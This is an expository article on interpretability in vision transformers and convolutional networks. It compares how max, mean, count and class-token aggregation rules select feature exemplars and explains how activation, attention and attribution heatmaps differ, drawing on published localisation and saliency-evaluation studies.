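# Image-level and patch-level aggregation when locating features in vision transformers

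## Tokens, features, aggregation rules and heatmaps

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. It computes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, for each patch and often one more for the whole image. Well-known examples are the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

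To understand what happens inside a vision transformer, researchers look for features, which are directions or units in its vectors that appear to represent one visual property, such as blue feathers or sand. To find out what a feature represents, they usually collect the images on which it is most active, called its exemplars, and look for what those images share. They then overlay a heatmap on each exemplar to see where the feature is active.

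Ranking images and drawing a heatmap both involve a choice that is easy to overlook. A feature has a separate value on every patch, 196 of them in a common model, but ranking images requires a single number per image. The aggregation rule reduces the patch values to that number, so it determines which images a researcher looks at. The word "heatmap" can refer to three different measurements, which can highlight different parts of the same image.

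### Cutting an image into patches

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, and the result became the standard design for vision transformers. A text transformer works on tokens, which are vectors that represent words or pieces of words. In a vision transformer, the tokens represent squares of the image instead.

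Take an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, and cut it into squares of P by P pixels. The number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}.$$

Dividing an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model lines these up in a row and multiplies the row by a learned matrix to produce a vector called the patch token. In the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ("Base"), the token has 768 numbers, and in the largest it has 1,280. Every later layer updates the token's values but not its length or its place in the grid.

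The token sequence does not record which patches were next to each other in the image, so the model adds to each token a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one position in the sequence. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches close to each other tend to have similar position embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column.

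Patch size also limits the resolution of every later heatmap. Halving P gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many comparisons between them, so fine grids take much more compute. A heatmap from the model above has 196 cells, even if software smooths it for display.

### Attention and the class token

Transformer layers alternate between two operations. One is a small network that transforms each token separately, using the same weights for every token. The other is self-attention, the only operation that passes information between tokens.

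Vaswani and colleagues describe attention as a weighted sum. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of token i's query with the key of every token j and divides it by the square root of the key length d. It then applies the softmax function, which converts any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the sum of all the values under these weights:

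$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Suppose an image has three tokens, for a dog, some grass and some sky, and the sky token's query gives scaled products of 2 with the dog's key and 0 with the other two. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.79 for the dog and 0.11 for each of the others, so what attention adds to the sky token is weighted mostly toward the dog token.

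A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The Base model has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. The layer then adds the heads' combined result to the token's existing vector. Because of this "residual connection", a patch token midway through the network is the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream and most often look for features there.

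A patch token does not necessarily describe its own patch. Each layer of a convolutional network, the older standard design for vision, combines only neighbouring positions, but a vision transformer's attention layers are global from the start, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out. They measured the average distance across the image over which each head gathers information. Some heads already covered most of the image in the lowest layers, others stayed local, and the distance grew with depth. A token's grid position is where its vector began, and how well the token's content still matches that position should be checked in each model. The match is weakest in artifact tokens, which are patch tokens with abnormally large vectors that often sit on plain background. Some models now include extra register tokens to hold the image-wide information that artifact tokens would otherwise carry.

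The class token, written [CLS], is an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues borrowed the idea from the language model BERT and placed the token at the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 197 tokens in the example above. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so it gets all its information about the picture through attention. The model's classifier receives only the final class token.

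In a model of this design, the patch tokens that leave the last layer do not affect the prediction, because no later operation uses them. A patch affects the output only through the information the class token receives from it in the last layer or earlier. A feature found on the patch tokens after the last layer may therefore be real and still have no effect on the classification.

Some image encoders have no class token, and a common substitute is the average of all the patch vectors. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) follow this practice for their image-level vectors in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

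### Features and sparse autoencoders

In its simplest form a feature is a direction in the space of token vectors. If $x_j$ is the vector of patch j and $w$ is the direction, the feature's activation on that patch is

$$h_j = w \cdot x_j ,$$

which is large when the vector points the same way as $w$. A single neuron is the special case in which $w$ has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

Single neurons are hard to study because many are polysemantic, meaning they are active in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. On this view, the task is to recover these directions, which far outnumber the entries in the vector.

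A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for doing this. It rewrites a token vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard version. The encoder computes all the feature activations at once:

$$h = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

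Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as the detector for one feature. The terms $b$ are learned offsets, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero, so that a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes, scaled by its activation. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

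$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lvert h_k \rvert .$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation of feature k. The squared term penalises reconstruction error, the sum penalises activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The activation penalty pushes the network towards using few features at a time. Without it, a dictionary with many more entries than the vector has dimensions could reconstruct the vector in countless ways, most of them of no interest.

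Other versions replace the penalty with a hard limit. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses this variant on CLIP with K = 30, so a token has 30 active features on average, but some have more and others fewer.

The dictionaries are large. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers, and Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, used 49,152. The decoder also lets a researcher edit a feature by lowering its activation and rebuilding the vector. When Stevens and colleagues lowered a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

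What a feature can mean depends on which tokens the autoencoder was trained on. Lim and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on all the tokens from the second-to-last layer of a CLIP model, including the class token, so each feature has a value on every patch and on the class token. Stevens and colleagues trained on patch tokens only. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) fits one dictionary to patch tokens and another to image-level vectors, because the two kinds of vector may differ in distribution and even in length. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) also uses two dictionaries. With separate dictionaries, feature 500 on the patches and feature 500 on the class token are unrelated. Scoring an image by a feature's activation on the class token therefore makes sense only if the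 feature's dictionary covers the class token.

A feature that an autoencoder has found need not correspond to a human concept. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this with language models. A language model received captions of image patches, along with a feature's activation on each, and wrote one sentence on what the feature responds to. A language model then predicted the activations on new captions from that sentence alone. The correlation between predicted and true activations, averaged over features, ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset. Captions of small patches lose a good deal of detail, which may partly explain the low correlations. But standard technical measures such as reconstruction quality did not track these correlations, so a well-trained autoencoder does not guarantee readable features. A correct label can also be too vague.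 Ro and colleagues note that a feature called "dog" may draw on the whole animal or mainly on the texture of its fur.

### Four rules for scoring an image

Fix one feature and one image. Let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the feature's activations on the N patches, all zero or positive, and let $h_{\text{cls}}$ be its activation on the class token. Four rules cover most of what a researcher might do to obtain a single score, and published studies differ in which of them they use:

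$$S_{\max} = \max_j h_j, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_j,$$

$$S_{\text{count}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[h_j > \tau], \qquad S_{\text{cls}} = h_{\text{cls}} .$$

In the count, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The maximum ranks an image only by its strongest patch out of 196, so it favours small, intense spots. This suits a feature for something small, such as a beak or a wristwatch, which may occupy only a patch or two. It also makes the rule fragile, because one accidental activation counts as much as a genuine one.

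The mean favours broad coverage, with some credit for strength. If n patches are active and their average activation is m, then

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{n}{N} \times m ,$$

so the score is the active share of the image multiplied by the typical intensity there. Doubling the area has the same effect as doubling the intensity. Small objects lose out: a beak on one patch at an activation of 10 scores 0.05 in a grid of 196, while a faint texture at 0.1 over the entire image scores 0.1.

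Counting the patches where a feature's activation exceeds a threshold measures the feature's area but not its intensity. Patches with activations of 0.6 and 60 contribute equally if both are above the threshold, so no single activation can dominate the score. However, the result depends on the chosen threshold, and ties are common because the score is always a whole number.

The class-token rule uses only the class token, so it favours information the network has gathered about the whole image. A feature can be active on the class token and inactive on every patch, or the reverse. The score has no location, so a researcher who ranks images this way needs another source for the heatmap.

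Similar trade-offs appear when researchers pool entire vectors for classification, a related but different task. *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (2026) describes how tokens with little meaningful content dilute the signal from other tokens under the mean, but leave the largest activations mostly unchanged under the maximum. Neither rule was consistently more accurate. For language models, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that the maximum strengthens signals present in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers than the mean. The maximum did best on two of three text-scoring tasks. On the third, the best choice was the vector of the last token, which resembles a class token because it has gathered information from all the tokens before it. These results give little support for a single best rule for all features.

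For an encoder without a class token, averaging the patch vectors and then encoding the average can give a different result from encoding each patch and averaging the activations, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a feature's value before the ReLU is +4 on one patch and −4 on another, encoding the average vector gives an activation of 0, while averaging the two activations gives 2.

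Aggregation can also be part of training an interpretability method. Benou and Riklin Raviv link their two dictionaries through a matrix that approximates each image-level feature as a combination of a few patch-level features. The matrix takes patch activations pooled over the grid as input, so the pooling rule influences which patch-level features the method connects to which image-level features.

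### A worked ranking

An invented example shows how much the four rules can differ. The feature responds to dogs, the grid has 3 by 3 patches, and the threshold is 0.5. Image A shows a small dog in the distance. Image B shows a shaggy carpet that weakly activates the feature in every patch. Image C shows a dog that fills a third of the frame. Image D shows a beach with a dog in one corner, but the feature is active only in a patch of blank sky. Patches not listed have an activation of 0, and bold marks the highest score in each column.

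| Image | Active patches | Maximum | Mean | Count | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one at 9 | 9 | 1.0 | 1 | **5** |
| B | nine at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **9** | 0 |
| C | three at 6 | 6 | **2.0** | 3 | 2 |
| D | one at 12 | **12** | 1.33 | 1 | 3 |

Each rule ranks a different image first. A researcher who used the maximum would first see a heatmap on blank sky and might label the feature "sky" or dismiss it as uninterpretable. With the count, they would first see the carpet and might choose a label such as "rough texture". The mean and the class token both rank a picture of dogs first, but the two pictures are very different.

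Suppose we change the stray activation in D from 12 to 0 and leave everything else the same. Under the maximum, D falls from first place to last and A now wins with 9. The other three rules keep their winners: C under the mean with 2.0, B under the count with 9, and A under the class token with 5. The class token result cannot change here because the deletion only alters a number recorded on a patch. If the deletion had happened inside the network, before a later attention layer, the class token's value could have changed too.

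The mean is resistant to strays only up to a point. All four images have the same number of patches, so ranking by the mean is the same as ranking by the sum. Image C has a sum of 18, so a stray above 18 would have beaten it. On a 14 by 14 grid, a dog that fills a third of the frame covers about 65 patches. With an activation of 6 each, these add up to 390, so a single stray would have to exceed 390 to win. A finer grid therefore makes the mean less sensitive to isolated activations, as long as the feature responds to something that fills a fair share of the image.

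Researchers rarely look at only the top image, and a shortlist changes more easily than the top image does. The top two images under the mean are C and D, so a researcher would still see the sky patch. After the deletion, the top two are C and A. The class-token shortlist, A and D, also includes the beach scene. A weakness of the count is that its ranking depends on the threshold. If the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1, the carpet's score drops from 9 to 0 and C comes first instead.

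### Three kinds of heatmap

The next step after choosing exemplars is to mark the relevant part of each. Activation maps, attention maps and attribution maps measure different things, although all three appear as a coloured grid over a photograph.

An activation map shows where a feature is active. Its value at patch j is $h_j$, the same number that goes into the aggregation rules. Lim and colleagues use the map as a soft mask, multiplying each patch of the image by its activation so that inactive areas fade out. The map locates the tokens that carry the feature, but it does not identify which property of those patches the feature encodes. Gu and colleagues show pairs of features that are active on nearly the same regions, although one encodes the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The map also does not establish that the evidence came from the highlighted patches, because attention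 moves information freely around the grid.

An attention map shows how one token, usually the class token, distributes its attention weights over the patches. For the class token, the value at patch j is $a_{\text{cls},j}$ from the softmax formula above. That formula has no term for a feature, so the map is the same whichever feature a researcher is studying. The map does vary by layer and head, and the Base model produces 144 class-token maps for each image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published maps that trace attention from the output token back to the image, and judged that their model attends to regions relevant to the classification.

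Such maps need careful reading for two reasons. The weights must add up to 1, so some patches receive weight even in an image with nothing of interest in it. The weight also determines only part of what a patch contributes, because the model multiplies it by the patch's value vector. A patch with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.3, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. The second patch contributes more but would look three times fainter on the map.

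An attribution map shows how much each patch contributed to a chosen result. It requires a target y, which may be the score for a class or the activation of one feature on one token. The most basic ingredient is the gradient

$$g_p = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p},$$

which states how much y would change if the vector of patch p changed slightly. Gu and colleagues compute it for a feature on the class token, and in this way connect an image-level feature, which has no location of its own, to particular patches. A gradient measures sensitivity, however, and y can be sensitive to something that is absent from the patch. To find the patch-level features that support the target, they therefore multiply each feature's sensitivity by its actual activation.

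The target can also be a feature on a patch token. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trace a single activation back through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer's layers to the patches of the input image. Different methods for this backward step can give different results because they divide credit differently. An attribution map is thus an estimate of what the model's computation depends on. The accuracy of that estimate, or of any heatmap used for the same purpose, is called its faithfulness. It needs a separate test, such as removing the highlighted patches and measuring the effect on the target.

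The three maps can differ for image D, the beach scene. Its activation map has one bright cell, in the sky. If the sky token acquired the feature through attention to the dog in the corner, an attribution map for that activation would be bright on the dog. The class token's attention map might be bright on the sky, the dog or neither, depending on the head. All three maps would be correct, and the dog would explain the activation that looked spurious in the ranking.

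## Average and maximum pooling in convolutional networks, 2014 to 2018

Vision researchers compared maximum and average pooling in convolutional networks several years before transformers were applied to images. The pooling rule was part of the network and reduced a grid of values to one score per class. Because training adjusted the network to improve those scores, the choice of rule affected what the network learned as well as where a heatmap was bright.

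A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image or over the previous layer's output. Each filter, also called a unit, produces a feature map, a grid with one activation per position. The last convolutional layer often has hundreds of feature maps on a coarse grid, such as 14 by 14. Many classifiers of the early 2010s then passed these maps through fully connected layers, which mix all positions and so hide where the evidence for a class came from.

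Work on weakly supervised localisation made pooling important. In this problem, a network learns only from labels for whole images, such as "dog", and researchers then measure how well its internal maps locate the object. These labels take much less work to produce than boxes drawn around every object in a training set.

### Training with the maximum

In *Is object localization for free?* (2015), Oquab, Bottou and colleagues placed a maximum at the end of the network. They adapted a classifier for 224 by 224 pixels so that it could slide over a larger picture in steps of 32 pixels, producing a score for every class at every position. A picture of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has 58 × 26 such positions. If $s_c(j)$ is the score of class c at position j, the score for the image is

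$$S_c = \max_j s_c(j).$$

Since $S_c$ is the score of a single window, training backpropagates the error only through that window. When the image contains a dog, the update raises the score of the window that scored highest for "dog". When the image has no dog, the update lowers the score of the most dog-like window. The highest-scoring window may not contain the dog, but Oquab and colleagues expected such mistaken updates to do little harm because they should not be consistent across the dataset.

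The test was whether the highest point of a class's map fell inside a hand-drawn box for that class, with a tolerance of 18 pixels. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and also depends on how well the network's outputs separate images with the object from images without it. On Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, the network reached 74.5, while always pointing at the centre of the image gave 50.9. On COCO, which has 80 kinds of object in cluttered scenes, the figures were 41.2 and 19.1. R-CNN, a detector trained with boxes, scored 74.8 on Pascal VOC, almost the same as this network, which was trained without them.

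The network was much worse at finding an object's extent. When Oquab and colleagues used its scores to choose boxes, average precision was 11.7 if a box had to overlap the true one by half, and 43.5 if an overlap of a tenth was enough. They suggested that this was because the network concentrated on distinctive parts, such as an aeroplane's propeller, and because training did not take a maximum over image scales. Some classes also depended heavily on context. For example, a baseball field is strong evidence for a baseball bat, so the network could get the label right without finding the bat.

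### The mean and the class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the mean instead. They removed the fully connected layers, averaged each of the last feature maps over its N positions, and passed the averages to a linear classifier. If $f_k(j)$ is the activation of unit k at position j, and $w_{ck}$ is the classifier's weight from unit k to class c, then

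$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f_k(j)\right).$$

Both operations are sums, so their order can change:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j M_c(j), \qquad M_c(j) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, f_k(j).$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM). Suppose a unit for snouts has a weight of 2 for "dog" and a unit for wheels has a weight of −1. A cell where their activations are 3 and 1 has a value of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The class score is exactly the mean of the map, apart from a constant term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. The score can therefore be divided exactly among the cells of the last feature map, but dividing it among regions of the image requires a further assumption about which pixels each cell depends on.

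The rearrangement does not work if the network takes the maximum of each feature map before the classifier, because the maxima can come from different cells and their weighted sum need not match the value of any one cell. Oquab and colleagues avoided this problem by computing class scores at every position first and then taking the maximum.

### Whole objects and telling parts

The gradient explains why the two rules should train different detectors. If the class score is either the mean or the maximum of a map $M_c$, then a small change in one cell has the following effect:

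$$\text{mean: } \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial M_c(j)} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad \text{maximum: } \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial M_c(j)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{at the highest cell} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

A dog might cover four cells, with values of 8 on the head, 3 on the back, 2 on the legs and 1 on the tail. Raising the legs from 2 to 6 raises the mean of these cells from 3.5 to 4.5 but leaves the maximum at 8. Training with the mean can therefore improve the score by making filters respond to legs, which doesn't help when training with the maximum as long as the head scores higher.

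Average pooling produces gradients as large on the background as on the dog. The background usually stays dark in the map because grass also appears in images with other labels, and training on those images lowers its contribution to "dog". If a background nearly always appears with an object, this correction is weak and the map can spread onto the background.

Zhou and colleagues tested both rules on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories, using the GoogLeNet network. To get a box from a map, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's highest value and drew a box around the largest connected region. Localisation counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right. In the "top-5" version, only one of the network's five best guesses has to be right. The table gives error rates in per cent.

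| Network | Classification, top-1 / top-5 | Localisation, top-1 / top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified GoogLeNet, mean | 35.0 / 13.2 | 56.4 / 43.0 |
| Modified GoogLeNet, maximum | 35.6 / 13.9 | 57.8 / 45.3 |
| Original GoogLeNet | 31.9 / 11.3 | 60.1 / 49.3 |

Average pooling localised better than maximum pooling, as expected from the gradient argument, but only by 1.4 points in top-1 and 2.3 in top-5, and some of that gain may come from its slightly better classification. The original GoogLeNet had the worst localisation despite classifying best, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to its coarser grid of 7 by 7 cells, compared with 14 by 14 in the modified versions. The networks also differ in their layers, but grid size may well have mattered more than the pooling rule.

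Such small differences can also come from how researchers turn maps into boxes. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) found no significant progress over CAM when every method had the same number of hand-drawn boxes for tuning its settings, although papers on later methods had reported large gains. A table in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives CAM an average score of 61.2 over three datasets, and five later methods between 59.2 and 60.9. Zhou and colleagues used the same 20% threshold for both pooling rules, which may have disadvantaged maps with one sharp peak.

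Other pooling rules fall between the average and the maximum. *Viraliency* (2017) describes averaging only the n highest values in a map, which gives the maximum when n is 1 and the mean when n covers the whole grid. In the previous section's ranking example, n = 3 would give scores of 6 for the large dog (C), 4 for the beach with the stray activation (D), 3 for the distant dog (A) and 0.8 for the carpet (B). *Ordinal Pooling* (2021) lists another rule among earlier proposals, a smooth version of the maximum that gives similar weight to positions with similar scores. Both rules have a setting that the researcher must choose, and the best value depends on the size of the relevant object.

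### Labelling units with Network Dissection

CAM starts from a class that the network already has, but researchers first need to find out what an internal unit responds to. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated this by comparing each unit's feature maps with regions that people had labelled. Their dataset, Broden, covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly with a label for each pixel.

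The method begins with a threshold $T_k$ for each unit k, set so that only 0.5% of the unit's activations across all positions and images exceed it. On a 14 by 14 grid this is about one cell per image on average, although these cells cluster in the images that contain the unit's preferred pattern. Next, the method enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation and keeps the area above $T_k$ as a mask $M_k$. If $L_c$ is the area with label c, the score is

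$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|},$$

the shared area divided by the combined area. The sums run over all images with labels of the relevant category, so the method never reduces an image to a single score. It calls unit k a detector for c if the result exceeds 0.04, and keeps the best label if there are several.

The 0.04 threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. But it can be impossible to reach for very common labels. A unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of the dataset, so the unit cannot score 0.04 for a colour that covers more than about 12.5% of it, even if it responds only to that colour. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the relative order of the networks.

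Human raters also judged whether the labels fitted the image regions that most activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple visual patterns. A unit cannot get the right label if its concept is missing from the dataset. A good overlap shows where a unit is active, but not whether the network's prediction depends on that unit.

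In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of that last layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation, which preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. In this network, at least, single units were far easier to label than random mixtures.

### Testing heatmaps

By 2018 researchers had many ways to make a heatmap for a class. Grad-CAM extended CAM to other architectures by replacing the classifier weight $w_{ck}$ with the gradient of the class score with respect to feature map k, averaged over positions, and setting negative values in the resulting heatmap to zero. Guided backpropagation traced gradients back to the pixels but discarded negative values at each ReLU. These methods often produced different heatmaps, and researchers devised several tests to compare them.

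*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which takes the highest point of a map and counts a hit if it lies on an object of the chosen class. The paper also counted points within 15 pixels of the object as hits. Accuracy is the proportion of hits, averaged over classes. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.5% on Pascal VOC, so a score of 75% or 80% is less impressive than it looks. On a harder subset, in which the objects are small and other classes are present, pointing at the centre scores 42.6% and CAM scores 61.9%.

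The pointing game uses only a map's peak, so it does not measure how well the map covers an object's full extent. One of Zhang and colleagues' methods had the best pointing score with GoogLeNet, 85.1%, but a 57.0% error rate when they used its maps to draw boxes on ImageNet. A variant that highlighted more of each object had a lower pointing score, 79.3%, but also a lower box error rate, 38.7%.

Agreement with human boxes is also weak evidence of faithfulness. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, a correct heatmap should highlight the road, but the pointing game would count that as a miss. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used this example to argue for tests that change the image and measure the model's response. Deletion removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks most important, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed,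 so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as deletion removes each quarter of the image. The area under the curve is about 0.23. Another map of the same image might give 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, for an area of about 0.68, which means it ranked the important pixels last. The score depends only on the order of the pixels, so two maps with very different colours but the same ranking get identical scores.

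These curves measure dependence directly, but the result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that restoring an oval region onto a plain canvas may lead a classifier to predict "balloon", so they used blur for insertion. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones, so the two tests can rank methods differently for much the same reason that the mean and the maximum rank images differently.

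The weight-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. A second test compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels with heatmaps from networks that had memorised shuffled labels.

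Failing the test is a strong reason not to use a method for debugging a model, but passing does not establish that a map is faithful, because any map that changes with the weights can pass, even if it highlights the wrong pixels. The outcome also depends on the measure of similarity and the choice of images. Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a blank image. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Guided backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label.

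### The assumption of locality

CAM and Network Dissection both enlarge a coarse grid and lay it over the image. This makes sense if each cell depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. In a convolutional network, a cell can depend only on a region of the image called its receptive field. In deep networks the receptive field may cover the whole image, but its pixels do not all affect the cell equally.

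In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Luo, Li and colleagues explained why. A pixel near the centre of the field can influence the cell through many paths, and a pixel at the edge through very few. For n layers of k by k filters with equal weights, the field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, but the influence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of

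$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

With 20 layers of 3 by 3 filters, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the influence of its pixels has a standard deviation of only about 3.7 pixels, so roughly 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the central 15 pixels. In a network trained to label street scenes, Luo and colleagues measured an effective width of about 150 pixels, compared with a theoretical width of 505. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) had reported a similar gap in a scene classifier, with a measured width of about 72 pixels and a theoretical width of 195.

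These widths still span several cells, so the evidence for a bright cell may lie a little to one side of it, but it rarely comes from the opposite corner of the picture. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that vision transformers lack this built-in locality. In a transformer, a bright cell's position is therefore a less reliable guide to where its evidence came from.

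## What class tokens and patch tokens carry, from 2020

The design of a vision transformer does not guarantee that a patch token will continue to represent its own patch, so researchers have had to measure how well trained models preserve that link. The strength of the link varies with the layer, the training objective and the readout, the step that turns the final tokens into a prediction.

### Two readouts

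The classifier in the first vision transformers received either the final class token or the average of the final patch tokens. The convolutional networks behind class activation maps also used averaging. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried it in a vision transformer, accuracy was very poor, but they traced the entire gap to the learning rate. With a suitable rate for each, the two methods were about equally accurate. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists CeiT and T2T-ViT among later designs that use a class token, and Swin and CPVT among those that average.

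Although the accuracy is similar, the two readouts train the patch tokens differently. Let $e_c$ be the classifier's weight vector for class c and $x_j$ the final vector of patch j. The class score and its gradient are

$$\text{class token: } S_c = e_c \cdot x_{\text{cls}}, \quad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j} = 0, \qquad \text{average: } S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j e_c \cdot x_j, \quad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j} = \frac{e_c}{N}.$$

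When a model classifies from a class token, the final patch tokens receive no training signal. Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* that averaging gives every patch token the same push towards the class vector, even on the background. Neither readout trains a final patch token to describe its own patch. Training is more likely to have this effect on patch tokens in earlier layers, because later attention layers use them.

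### Probing single tokens

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, trained models with each readout and tested whether the final tokens kept their location. Their first test used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of vectors for the same images and is high when images that are close together in one set are also close together in the other. They compared one final token with the raw pixels at each position in the grid, over about 10,000 images at a time.

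In the model with a class token, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. The match between a token and its own patch was much weaker in the model that averaged and in a convolutional network, which also ends by averaging.

For the second test, Raghu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, on one token position at a time, with ten labelled images per ImageNet class. Probes on single patch tokens did poorly in the class-token model but well in the higher layers of the averaging model. By the averaging model's last layer, a probe on one token was about as accurate as a probe on all of them pooled. Raghu and colleagues concluded that the averaging model's tokens all come to hold similar, image-wide information, while the class-token model's patch tokens stay local.

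However, CKA only compares positions with each other. A token can resemble its own patch more than any other patch and still hold a lot of information about the rest of the image.

### The last block as an average

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* For individual units in the Base model with 16-pixel patches, they generated images that maximised the sum of a unit's activations over all patches, and found real images that activated it strongly. One unit in layer 5 seemed to respond to gravel. On a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, its activation map covered the road but not the lizard. A unit in the last layer responded to shopping carts, but its map was almost uniform across the picture.

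To test this over many units, they took the images that most activated each unit and blacked out every patch where its activation was 0.5 or less. They then blacked out a growing share of the remaining patches and counted how many patches stayed active. If each activation depends on its own patch, removing 30% of the patches should remove about 30% of the activity. The decline was linear in every layer except the last.

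Two further experiments measured what the last block does:

- Ghiasi and colleagues kept the class token out of the first 11 blocks and inserted it only at block 12, with a starting value that was the same for every image. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.20% to 78.61%, so a single block was enough for the class token to collect most of what it needed.
- They applied the model's own classifier, without retraining, to each final patch token instead of the class token. Average accuracy over positions was 75.75%, and the best position reached 80.16%.

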